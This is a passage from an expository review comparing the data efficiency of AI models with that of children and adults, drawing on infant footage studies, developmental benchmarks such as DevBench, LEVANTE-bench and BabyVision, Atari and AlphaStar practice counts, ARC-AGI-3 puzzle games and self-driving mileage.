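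Most of what people said was of little use for learning the names of objects. Frank and colleagues used Gemini, Google's language model, to rate how clearly each utterance referred to something visible in the frame paired with it. Gemini rated 10% of the pairs as having a clear reference, though two people's judgments of a sample suggested that the true share was closer to 16%. The remaining talk was about things out of view, or about nothing in particular.

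This small share contained most of the useful information. A model trained only on the clear pairs scored 88.8%, while one trained on ten times as many pairs scored 81.6%. Removing the clear pairs from the full collection greatly reduced accuracy, but removing the same number of unclear pairs, with similar words and lengths, slightly improved it. Consistent with this, EgoBabyVLM reported a near-zero score for how well the language in infant footage fits the images.

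Toddlers pay close attention to what a speaker is looking at, and those more sensitive to such cues tend to learn words faster. This attention may help children pick out good examples, much as Gemini does. If children learn mostly from moments when they and the speaker attend to the same thing, they avoid much of the noise that the model has to average out. Frank and colleagues suggest building models that learn for themselves which utterances to learn from.

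Models trained on footage from one child or a few did about as well as models trained on the same amount of footage pooled from many children. This makes it more reasonable to substitute the combined recordings for a longer record of one child, which nobody has; no child in BabyView contributed more than 192 hours.

### Converting footage into years

To compare models with children, researchers need to express a model's training as a child's age. Frank and colleagues assume that a child is awake for 4,000 hours a year and hears 697 utterances an hour, the average in their recordings. A year of experience is then about 2.8 million pairs, and

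developmental time in years = pairs used in training ÷ 2.8 million

The table applies the figure of 4,000 waking hours to the recordings in this field.

| Recording | Hours | Equivalent waking time |
|---|---|---|
| Footage of S used in 2024 | 61 | 6 days |
| Most-recorded child in BabyView | 192 | 18 days |
| All of S's footage | 221 | 20 days |
| BabyView, 48 children in English | 2,441 | 7 months |

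For the First 1,000 Days models, Raviv and colleagues calculate age using only hours with speech near the child, and assume 2 to 8 of them a day depending on age. On this basis, their smallest collection, 1,900 hours, lasted a model until about 14 months of age. It would have lasted less than 6 months at 4,000 hours a year, a figure that counts all the hours a child is awake. Neither method is wrong, but a month of "age" represents a different amount of input in each study.

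Frank and colleagues point out that the rate of speech they use is probably too high, since parents tend to record when people are talking. A lower rate would stretch the model's curve over more years. Their conversion also leaves out repetition. The models went through the footage 20 times in random order, so an age of seven months measures the amount of distinct data, not the amount of training.

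The children's side of the comparison needs a conversion too, because few one-year-olds have taken this picture test. Frank and colleagues started with parents' reports, from thousands of completed checklists, and assumed that a child picks the right picture if they know the word and otherwise guesses:

expected score = share of words known + (1 − share of words known) ÷ 4

A child who knows 60% of the words would get those right and guess a quarter of the rest correctly, scoring 70%. The comparison used the 40 test words that also appear on the checklist for younger children.

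The models began to match words with pictures after a small amount of data, then improved gradually. In a comparison at seven months, the model with internet-trained vision would be far ahead of the children. By 12 months, children had been awake for more hours than the BabyView collection contains, but their parents reported that they understood few of the words. During their second year, the children improved much faster than any of the models.

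The late start is partly due to how children's vocabulary is measured. Laboratory studies have found signs that infants understand some common nouns at 6 to 9 months, which parents may not notice. A better test of young infants might move the start of their curve earlier and make the rise less steep. But Frank and colleagues found the same pattern in older children, who again improved more steeply with experience than the models did. This result came from a picture vocabulary test for ages 5 to 12, which the children took themselves, so it did not depend on parents' impressions. The best model scored 48% on the test, partly because some of the test words never came up in the footage.

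Frank had found a similar acceleration in children when he compared them with language models trained on text. One possible explanation was that text models have nothing to attach words to. The new models connect words with images, but their learning still doesn't accelerate, so adding sight in this form is not enough. The remaining possibilities are that children change in other ways, such as improving in memory and attention, or that their vision keeps developing. The models' vision couldn't develop while they learned words, because Frank and colleagues had frozen it beforehand.

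### Learning to see from a child's footage

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake studied how much a network can learn to see from video recorded from a child's perspective. They trained networks on about 200 hours of unlabelled video from one child in SAYCam, then tested them on standard image tasks. On average, the best networks performed about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Results were similar for the other two children in SAYCam.

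Two hundred hours is less than three weeks of waking life, so 70% is a good result, but we can't tell from it how much more footage a model would need to gain the remaining 30%. BabyView has more than ten times as many hours, and networks trained on it still learned words much less well than networks trained on internet data.

Frank and colleagues found a clue to the reason when they checked whether each image network could sort the test photographs into the right categories before learning any words. All of them could do so almost perfectly, including those trained only on BabyView. The check was easy, because the average image that represented each category included the photograph being sorted. Still, the networks could evidently tell a clean picture of a ball from a clean picture of a shoe. They had much more trouble supporting word learning from real footage, where the ball may be small,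 blurred or half hidden behind a chair.

The experiments with newborn chicks fit this explanation, since the networks that matched the chicks in Pandey and colleagues' study had trained on views of a single object with no clutter around it. Such experiments also control what the learner sees far better than studies using head cameras do. Together with the sorting test, the chick experiments suggest that a network can learn to recognize an isolated object from a realistic amount of visual experience, and that crowded scenes cause the difficulty.

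Children might deal with crowded scenes better for several reasons. A two-year-old has been awake for roughly 8,000 hours, far longer than the footage in any dataset. Children can also walk around a chair to see what is behind it, or pick up a toy and fill their view with it. They may also inherit part of what they need. Frank and colleagues allow for this possibility and cite *Zero-shot world models are developmentally efficient learners* (2026), by Khai Loong Aw and colleagues.

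Researchers can't yet distinguish between these explanations using existing recordings. Training a network on 8,000 hours of one child's view would show whether the amount of footage is the main problem, but the longest recording of a single child in BabyView or SAYCam is 221 hours. Until someone records more of one child's view, researchers have to pool recordings from many children, as Frank and colleagues did, or make better use of the hours they have.

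## Scoring models against children of known ages

To say that a model performs like a six-year-old, researchers need to know how six-year-olds perform. Psychologists give a test to many children and record the typical score at each age, and these scores are the test's norms. If a typical six-year-old gets 70 of 100 questions right, a model that also gets 70 has an age equivalent of six on that test, provided it took the test under similar conditions.

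### Where norms come from

For children under three, many vocabulary norms come from CDI checklists filled in by parents, from which researchers estimate how many words a typical child knows at each age and what share of children know each word. A model has no parent to report on it, so researchers must decide what counts as knowing a word. The First 1,000 Days required a model to predict the word's sounds, while Li (2025) adapted the checklist into a picture-vocabulary test. The two methods could assign the same model different ages. The CDI is safer for comparing the order in which children and models learn words, which depends less on how strict the criterion is.

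In a forced-choice vocabulary test, a child hears a word and points to one of several pictures, usually four. A model can take almost the same test, as those trained on children's footage did. This makes forced choice the most direct way to assign a model an age, but it measures only whether the learner can pick the right picture from those shown. A child who has never heard the word "swordfish" may still pick the right picture by ruling out a spoon, a chair and a hat.

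Babies can't point reliably, so researchers measure how long babies look at the picture that matches a word. Infants are easily distracted, so the resulting norms mostly describe groups rather than individuals. The norms also have no natural pass mark, since looking at the right picture 60% of the time doesn't mean knowing 60% of the words. Researchers can't measure a model's gaze, but they can check whether it has trouble telling apart the same pairs of pictures that infants do.

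### DevBench

Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DevBench*, put together seven tests of vocabulary, grammar and meaning, along with people's answers to each item. They compared patterns of response as well as accuracy, because two learners can get the same score by making different mistakes. For tests with a choice of answers, they used a measure called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all the answers of h × ln(h ÷ m)

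Here h is the share of people who choose an answer, and m is the probability the model gives it. Suppose 60% of four-year-olds choose the swordfish, 30% a shark, 5% a teapot and 5% a shoe. A model with exactly those probabilities has a divergence of 0. A model that instead gives the teapot 30% and the shark 5% has a divergence of 0.45, even though it is right just as often. The team also adjusted how decisive each model was overall to match people as closely as possible, so the result mainly reflects which wrong answers the model tends to choose.

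The table shows the trained model, out of nine, that came closest to the human results on each test. For comparison, the team split the people into two random groups and measured how closely the groups matched each other. They also tested an untrained network. Lower scores are more human-like in the first five rows, and higher scores are more human-like in the last two.

| Test | People tested | Two groups of people | Closest trained model | Untrained network |
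|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and two pictures (looking) | 18, 24 and 30 months | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Word and four pictures | 3 to 12 years, adults | 0.091 | 0.179 | 0.740 |
| Sentence and four pictures | 11 to 12 years | 0.028 | 0.576 | 0.908 |
| Captions that differ in word order | Adults | – | 0.250 | 0.258 |
| First word that comes to mind | Children, adults | – | 0.495 | 0.495 |
| Similarity of pictures (looking) | 4, 10 and 14 months | 0.251 | 0.138 | 0.246 |
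| Odd one out of three pictures | Adults | – | 0.397 | 0.054 |

On simple words, the best models were about as close to toddlers as one group of toddlers was to another, but they were much further away on grammar. Models that were more accurate on a test also tended to make more human-like choices.

We can learn little about these models from three of the tests, because the untrained network did about as well as the trained ones or better. The 2024 model trained on 61 hours of one child's footage came closest of the trained models to the way infants group pictures, which Tan and colleagues took as a sign that its vision resembled theirs. But the untrained network scored higher, at 0.246 compared with 0.138, so the resemblance probably didn't come from seeing the world as a child does. On the four-picture vocabulary test, the child-trained model and the untrained network both scored 0.740.

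### LEVANTE-bench

*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to reasoning and to school-age children. It used about 309,000 answers from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Germany and Canada. The six tasks cover vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, stories about what characters believe or feel, and two kinds of visual puzzle. In matrix reasoning, the child completes a three-by-three grid of pictures. In mental rotation, the child decides which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third, rather than its mirror image.

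The software gives harder questions to children who are doing well, so their percentages aren't comparable. The researchers instead estimate each child's ability, θ, and each question's difficulty, δ, on a single scale. In the basic version of the formula:

probability of a correct answer = e^(θ − δ) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A child whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right, and a child one unit more able has a 73% chance. The full version also allows for guessing, which raises the 50% to 62.5% when there are four options. The team can then estimate how a child would have done on questions they never saw.

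The evaluation covered 19 models with downloadable weights and three commercial ones: GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered every question at least ten times, with the options reordered each time. Larger models generally did better. They were fairly strong on language and mathematics, and two of the commercial models got every mathematics question in the item-level comparison right. On mental rotation, every model scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even the commercial models were weak on matrix reasoning.

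Children and models also differed within tasks. Children were relatively better at addition and models at fractions, and the hardest mathematics questions for models involved counting objects in a picture. Children found flat shapes easier to rotate than solid ones, while models found solid shapes easier. On the mathematics and sentence tasks, the smallest models made mistakes like those of less able children, who were often younger, so a small model's low score on these tasks does somewhat resemble a young child's.

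The wording of the instructions can change a model's apparent age. In preliminary trials, a small Qwen model scored between 48% and 84% on vocabulary depending on the prompt. Tan and colleagues settled on one simple prompt for every model, which is fair across models but may understate what some of them can do. The norms for children also depend on the sample. The project recruited and tested children differently in each country and doesn't support comparing their abilities across countries.

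### BabyVision

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) is the most quoted comparison with children's ages. Its 388 questions involve finding small differences, following tangled lines, picturing objects in three dimensions and completing patterns. Chen and colleagues consulted textbooks for children under 12 and tests of visual development to decide which skills to cover. They collected pictures from the internet and had annotators write questions about them. They left out pictures that depended on reading or cultural knowledge, so that knowledge of language would help as little as possible.

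Eighty children from a single school, twenty each aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, answered 20 of the questions in a 45-minute class. According to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, the published chart shows average scores of about 40% for three-year-olds, 65% for six-year-olds and 88% for twelve-year-olds. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best model in January 2026, scored about 45%, and most of the others scored below the three-year-olds.

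Models have improved a lot since then. The table gives scores on all 388 questions, taken from the January results and Moonshot AI's documentation for *Kimi K2.6* in April and *Kimi K3* in the summer. A model can use Python, a programming language, to enlarge part of an image or measure it.

| Test-taker | Without Python | With Python |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (January) | 49.7 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 (April) | 39.8 | 68.5 |
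| Kimi K3 (summer) | – | 85.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (summer) | – | 88.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 (summer) | – | 90.5 |
| 16 adults with university degrees | 94.1 | – |

The best model's apparent rise from age four to past twelve in about half a year is uncertain, because the children answered only 20 of the questions and had no software to enlarge the pictures. Using Python raised Kimi K2.6's score by 29 points, more than the difference between three- and six-year-olds. Twenty questions are also too few to determine a precise age, since a score near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points.

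Chen and colleagues suggest that models fail because they turn a picture into something like a verbal description and lose the exact shapes. A model following a line through a tangle, for example, may switch to another line where the two cross. Later evidence suggests that part of the problem is how the picture reaches the model. *ResVision* (2026) describes a method of resizing images and inspecting parts of them in context, which raised the average score of four models from about 44% to 72%. The gain was 36 points on tasks involving small differences but only 11 on following lines and paths, so better access to detail evidently helps much less when the model has to keep track of something.

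### Questions that people find easy

Other recent tests use questions that are easy for people but have no age norms. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 short questions, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. They kept only questions that at least one model in their trials had got wrong, and only groups whose original version at least three of four people had solved.

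The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The people scored 91% on the original questions, so these models no longer trail people in average accuracy. When a group of four questions counted only if a model answered each one correctly on all four tries, the five models' average fell to 86%, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92%. Nobody tested people this way, but a person might also have scored below 100%, since all four people were right on only 86 of the 136 original questions.

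Across the 18 models tested, 73% of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, especially misjudged positions and miscounts. More time to reason didn't help much with these errors. When Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort went from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and rule-following, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses.

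These results are a reason to treat LEVANTE-bench's scores as a record of older models. GPT-6.2 Astra was fully consistent in 90% of groups on the spatial questions in Humanity's First Exam. Those questions aren't the same as mental rotation puzzles, however, and a newer model would have to take LEVANTE-bench before its result could be compared with children's.

### Infant physics

Psychologists study what babies expect of objects by showing them impossible events. For example, a ball rolls behind a screen, and then the screen drops to reveal nothing. If babies look longer at this than at an ordinary event, they probably expected the ball to be there. Chen and colleagues cite research that found such expectations in babies three to four months old.

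Researchers can give a version of this test to a model that predicts video. They show it a possible clip and a similar impossible one, and check whether its predictions are further off for the impossible clip. InfLevel, a benchmark published by Luca Weihs and colleagues in 2022, is based on infant experiments about three principles: objects continue to exist, they don't pass through one another, and they fall without support. In the DevBench paper, Tan and colleagues point out that InfLevel has no direct comparison with human data.

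It is hard to turn a model's score on the benchmark into an age. The infant experiments found that groups of babies looked longer at impossible events on average, but researchers can infer little from this about how many of the benchmark's clips a baby would get right. If a model reacts correctly to 80% of the clips, nobody can tell whether it is ahead of a four-month-old. To find out, researchers would have to show infants the same clips.

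### Agents that act their age

*Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents ChildAgentEval, a benchmark of ten tasks modelled on the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children, such as defining words, repeating digits, copying block designs and matching symbols against the clock. The model works through the tasks in a web browser. The researchers convert its raw scores with age tables, so that the same number of correct answers counts as a high score for a six-year-old and a low one for a sixteen-year-old.

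One study tested whether an agent can behave like a child of a chosen age, which might help it tutor one. Most models couldn't when simply told to act that age, and kept trying to get everything right. The researchers then gave them detailed limits on vocabulary, memory and reasoning, based on recordings and writing from children. With these limits, the stronger commercial models showed a clearer progression with age, mainly in their language. Their memory and visual reasoning were harder to restrict.

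A low age on this benchmark can therefore mean that a capable model is playing its role well. Another reason the IQ scores are rough is that Shen and colleagues applied established norms to new questions, which they wrote because the clinical ones are protected. Those norms are accurate only if children would find the new questions exactly as hard as the originals.

### Why a single mental age misleads

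A mental age combines scores from several tests into one number. Suppose a model has an adult's vocabulary but rotates shapes no better than a five-year-old, and children's average scores on the two tests are as follows (all figures are invented).

| Age | Vocabulary | Mental rotation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 55 | 57.5 |
| 7 | 72 | 65 | 68.5 |
| 9 | 82 | 75 | 78.5 |
| 12 | 90 | 85 | 87.5 |
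| 18 | 96 | 92 | 94 |
| **Model** | **96** | **55** | **75.5** |

The model's average score of 75.5 falls between those of seven- and nine-year-olds, which gives it a mental age of 8.4. If we instead find its age on each test, 18 and 5, and average those, we get 11.5. If we add a second vocabulary test with the same norms and results, the first method gives the same model a mental age of 9.9.

None of these ages predicts what the model can do. A typical child aged 8.4 would score 79 on vocabulary, 17 points below the model, and 72 on rotation, 17 points above it. Even equating the model with a five-year-old on rotation may overstate its ability, because a model that only guesses will often score 55 if the test has 100 questions with two options each.

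Mental age is more useful for children than for models because children's abilities tend to grow together, so a child's score on one test is some guide to their scores on others. Models have a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses. On LEVANTE-bench, even the commercial models' order of task difficulty was less like children's than one group of children's was like another's, mainly because the models were strong at vocabulary and very weak at mental rotation. In Humanity's First Exam, the kinds of question that were harder for people tended to be easier for models, with a correlation of −0.64 across 19 categories. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. A separate age for each ability is therefore more informative than a single mental age.

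### Why an age says nothing about learning speed

Suppose two models both match a typical ten-year-old on a vocabulary test, so both have a vocabulary age of ten. One trained on 45 million words, which is what a child hears in ten years at the Denver average. The other trained on about 11 trillion, like Llama 3.1. Counting only words, their data gaps are 1 and about 240,000. The vocabulary age shows roughly how much experience a child needs to reach that score, but we also need the amount of training data to compare how fast the models learn.

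A ranking by score alone omits the amount of training data, and including it can change which model looks impressive. On DevBench's sentence test, BLIP, a model trained on 14 million images, matched children's choices more closely than CLIP-large, which was trained on 400 million.

The best evidence would come from testing one model repeatedly as it trains and plotting the age of the children it matches on each test against the amount of data it has been trained on. Tan and colleagues tested saved versions of the model OpenCLIP and found that its choices became more like adults' as it trained. The BabyView study plotted vocabulary against hours of children's footage. The LEVANTE-bench team couldn't do this because they knew of no major family of vision-language models with versions saved during training, and had no access to a text-generating model of this kind trained on children's data.

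For the same reason, we can't tell from the rise in BabyVision scores whether models have become more efficient learners. The newer models may have had better designs, more images or more practice on similar puzzles. Such practice is easy to supply. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 extra examples for training.

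## Learning a new skill in games, puzzles and driving

Some comparisons count only practice on one task, such as two hours with an unfamiliar video game. This practice is easy to count because a game can log every button press. But people start with years of experience with objects, screens and rules, while many of the machines start with random parameters.

### Two hours of Atari

Atari 100k is a common test of how quickly a program can learn video games. It uses 26 games from an Atari console of the late 1970s and 1980s. The programs use reinforcement learning, trying things and adjusting their behaviour according to the rewards they get. A program may take 100,000 actions in each game (*Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, 2026). Each action lasts four frames, so the limit is 400,000 frames, or 1 hour 51 minutes of play at 60 frames a second.

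Researchers then convert the program's points to a scale on which random button-pressing scores 0 and a human player scores 1, a method *JEDI* (2026) also follows:

human-normalized score = (program's points − random points) ÷ (human's points − random points)

According to *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026), the human player learns the game under the same limit on practice as the AI. The test is therefore a fixed-data comparison, if we ignore everything the player learned before starting the game.

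Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe one of the strongest programs on this test. It learns a model of the game and uses it to plan:

1. One network turns the screen into a short list of numbers, the state.
2. A second network takes a state and an action, and predicts the next state and the reward.
3. Two more networks suggest promising actions and estimate how many points a state will eventually lead to.
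4. Before moving, the program picks several candidate actions and uses the second network to imagine what would follow each one. It repeatedly drops the weaker candidates and spends its remaining effort on the better ones.
5. It plays the winning action, then adjusts all the networks to fit what happened and what the search recommended.

Points are rare in many games, so a program that learned only from points would leave most of its data unused. EfficientZero V2 also learns at every step from the difference between the state it predicted and the state it reached.

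The program also learns more from old play by re-evaluating positions from early in training. It played badly then, so the points it earned are a poor guide to what a better player would have earned from the same positions. It simulates how it would now continue from each position and averages the results to get a new estimate of the position's value.

With two hours of play per game, EfficientZero V2 reached a mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29, and beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games. The mean is less informative than the median because one very high score can raise it a lot. A program that exactly matched the human in 25 games and scored 38 times the human level in the other would have a mean of 2.42. *JEDI* instead uses the average shortfall below human level, so a huge score in one game can't make up for a failure in another.

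EfficientZero V2 fails in some games, including Private Eye, a detective game with widely spaced rewards, where it made almost no progress. If a program rarely finds a reward, its model never learns where the rewards are, so the program can't plan how to reach them. People have a goal before they find any reward because they already know that a detective should look for clues.

Newer programs don't necessarily score higher. *Mixture-of-World Models* reports a score of 1.10 for a single model that handles all the games, slightly below the 1.14 its researchers got when they reran STORM, an earlier method. Their main gains were in size and in sharing one model between tasks.

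### Thousands of years of self-play

The best-known figures for machine practice are far larger. AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program, reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. It first learned to imitate about 18 years' worth of human games, then played against versions of itself for an estimated 13,300 years of game time.

DeepMind trained twelve learners at once for 44 days. The estimate breaks down as follows:

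- 13,300 years × 365 = about 4.9 million days of play
- 4.9 million ÷ 44 = about 110,000 days of play per day of training
- 110,000 ÷ 12 = about 9,200 days, or 25 years, per learner per day

Each learner therefore played for about 1,100 years. If a person becomes a competent player in 1,000 hours, the data gap is about 117,000 for the whole group of learners and 9,700 for a single learner. Even these ratios aren't fixed-skill comparisons, because a competent player is much weaker than AlphaStar was.

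AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, learned Go in only days, but it played roughly 40 million games in training, by Byrnes's estimate. Someone who played ten games a day would need about 11,000 years to play that many.

DeepMind had little reason to limit the number of games AlphaStar played, since a computer can simulate them easily and perfectly. EfficientZero V2, a program in the same family as AlphaZero, learned from two hours of play, although its games were much simpler than StarCraft. The 13,300 years of play that AlphaStar's developers used are therefore weak evidence of how much practice a neural network needs.

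Byrnes objects to this. If someone showed that AlphaZero needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", he would find that interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He thinks imagined practice replaces some of people's sensory input rather than adding to it, because people who play chess in their heads mostly stop paying attention to their surroundings. He also finds it implausible that the brain runs simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time.

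Whether to count imagined attempts as well as real ones depends on the purpose of the count. An engineer whose robot breaks when it falls cares about real attempts, because imagined ones don't damage the robot. For a comparison with the brain, it is better to report both numbers, just as BabyLM now counts repeated text as well as distinct text.

### What people bring to a new game

Dubey and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a simple game with platforms and ladders, then made versions that took away one kind of cue at a time:

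- Plain blocks replaced recognizable objects, such as keys and monsters.
- Extra blocks made it harder to see which things mattered.
- Background textures hid which surfaces and ladders a player could use.
- Things that worked the same way no longer looked the same.
- The whole game was on its side, so "down" pointed sideways.

Many of these changes slowed people down considerably. When the researchers masked the main object cues together, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. People explored almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorizing moves.

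The researchers also tested a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game of the same kind. Hiding what the objects were, or what they were for, made little difference to the program, because it started with no information about such things as ladders being for climbing. It did learn more slowly when similar things no longer looked alike.

In this game, prior knowledge made people at least ten times faster. The full benefit may be larger, because even in the hardest version the players knew how to work the controls and find their way around a screen, and they expected objects to stay where they were. Nobody can remove this knowledge from an adult, so the experiment doesn't measure how quickly a person would learn with no relevant experience.

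Tsividis and colleagues (2021) gave a program human-like starting knowledge, including concepts of objects, physics, agents and goals. The program used these concepts to form theories about how each new game worked, explored to test them, and planned using the theories that passed. It learned the study's Atari-style games with roughly as little experience as people did.

The program's success suggests that a fairly ordinary way of learning can be quick if the learner starts with the right concepts, which may help explain why people learn fast. It doesn't make deep learning any more efficient, because the program wasn't a deep neural network. It also doesn't show how a learner could get those concepts, because the researchers wrote them in by hand.

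### Puzzle games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a set of 135 puzzle games meant to make prior knowledge more equal. The games use only basic notions of objects, geometry, physics and agents. They contain no letters, numbers or recognizable things such as keys, and no conventions such as green for "go". François Chollet, who defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, helped design the benchmark.

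The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo button and clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to work as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number a person takes:

level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

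A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores 0. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first level to 5/15 for the last. A cap limits the extra credit for using fewer actions than the baseline.

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions on every level, and a model does this:

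| Level | Weight | Model's actions | Level score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 25% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 20 | 25% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 40 | 6.25% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 5/15 | Not finished | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | | | | **16.7%** |

The model finished four of the five levels, taking at most four times the human number of actions on each, yet it scores only 17%. A low score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore doesn't translate directly into a data gap.

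The human data come from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which tested 458 members of the public in San Francisco. Each person saw a game once and had a single attempt. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it, which leaves out those who got stuck.

Many people did get stuck. The organization's claim that people can solve every game means that at least two people solved each one. In the 25 public games, which are easier than the rest, players completed every level in only 145 of 342 attempts. In one game, 2 of 14 people succeeded. Some may have run out of time, since a 90-minute session covered about nine games. Still, a model that scores 100% has done better than a typical participant, who would fail some games.

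When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, every frontier model it tested scored below 1%. Much higher scores followed within six months. The table combines figures from *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's *Results* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
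| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The two columns differ in what the model retains. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes. With what ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier private reasoning, and the software condenses the history when it gets too long.

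Memory strongly affects how well a model learns a new game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The only changes were that the model kept its reasoning and condensed long histories. Part of its low official score in July therefore came from forgetting, which would handicap a person too.

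With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That makes the data gap about 0.5, if we count only actions in the new game. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model has worked out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected a gap in action efficiency to remain even after machines could finish the games.

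The count leaves out thinking, so, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a model can reason for any length of time between actions without losing points. GPT-6 Astra needed less experience than people but cost far more. Its run at that setting cost about $17,300 for 55 games, or $315 a game, while participants earned about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

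It is also hard to know what the models had practised beforehand. The foundation believes that developers' training data included many puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. In one test, Gemini 3 used the number code for colours from the earlier puzzles, although nobody had told it the code. Developers have had 25 public games to study since March and could generate many more. ARC Prize keeps the official test games private and designed them to differ from the public ones, which makes memorized solutions unlikely. General practice at working out the rules of small grid games could still have helped the models, and the participants in San Francisco had no such training.

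Some models still do badly. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.8% and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. But a weaker model can do much better with the right software around it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 75.6% on a public contest leaderboard using a compressed open model on a single graphics card.

### Learning without changing the parameters

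Frieder's system never trains on the games it is tested on. It tries a few actions, then saves files containing the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has ruled out and any scripts worth reusing. Everything it learns about a game is in those files or in the text the model is currently reading.

This is in-context learning, which works quite differently from pretraining. As a language model reads, it computes new internal numbers for each token, based partly on the tokens before it, while its parameters stay the same. If the prompt contains a few examples of a made-up notation, these numbers can come to represent its rules, and the model can use the notation straight away. Learning the same notation through pretraining would require many small updates to the parameters.

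In its notes on one game, GPT-6 Astra tracked its position with the line "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". When ARC Prize let the model run code, it wrote a program to solve a maze, then added others to deal with guards and moving patrols. The human participants had no such tools, so those runs measure the model and its software together.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, have a language model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan its moves. Tsividis and colleagues' program worked in much the same way, except that here the language model supplies the concepts, which it learned in pretraining, so nobody had to write them in. The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from the easier public games, and the team replayed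 low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result. But the method shows one way a neural network can acquire the starting knowledge that makes later learning fast.

A model that has finished pretraining is therefore closer to an adult learning a new game. The model has had extensive training and the adult has had years of learning, and both can now pick up some new things from very little new experience. But the model's training involves far more language. Even the minimum that in-context learning seems to need, 2.5 billion tokens, comes to about 19 times as many words as a child hears by adolescence.

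A model also loses what it learns in context when the context ends, unless it saves notes. To make a skill permanent, developers usually have to change the model's parameters, which is still slow. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that each new professional skill takes at least hundreds of human experts, who write examples and marking schemes. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning may attempt the same task hundreds or thousands of times. Even an extensively pretrained model therefore seems to need far more practice than a person to learn a skill through further training, though the gap looks smaller for skills that can be taught in a prompt.

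### Learning to drive

Driving is the most common everyday example. Patel says a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo's driverless cars passed a total of 100 million miles in July 2025, and Tesla reports that its customers have driven billions of miles with its driving software.

If we assume an average speed of 30 miles an hour, we can convert miles into hours and divide by the teenager's hours of practice. We can then divide by all the hours the teenager has been awake, which come to about 80,000 by age 16 at 14 hours a day.

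| Miles driven | Hours | ÷ 20 hours of practice | ÷ 80,000 hours of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.3 million | 170,000 | 40 |
| 1 billion | 33 million | 1.7 million | 400 |
| 10 billion | 330 million | 17 million | 4,000 |

Counting the teenager's life as experience divides every ratio by 4,000. Patel says the gap is still at least three to four orders of magnitude after this correction. On these assumptions, a gap of that size would require 2.4 to 24 billion miles of driving, which is consistent with Tesla's scale but far more than Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by 2025. Waymo also trains in simulation, which the road miles don't include.

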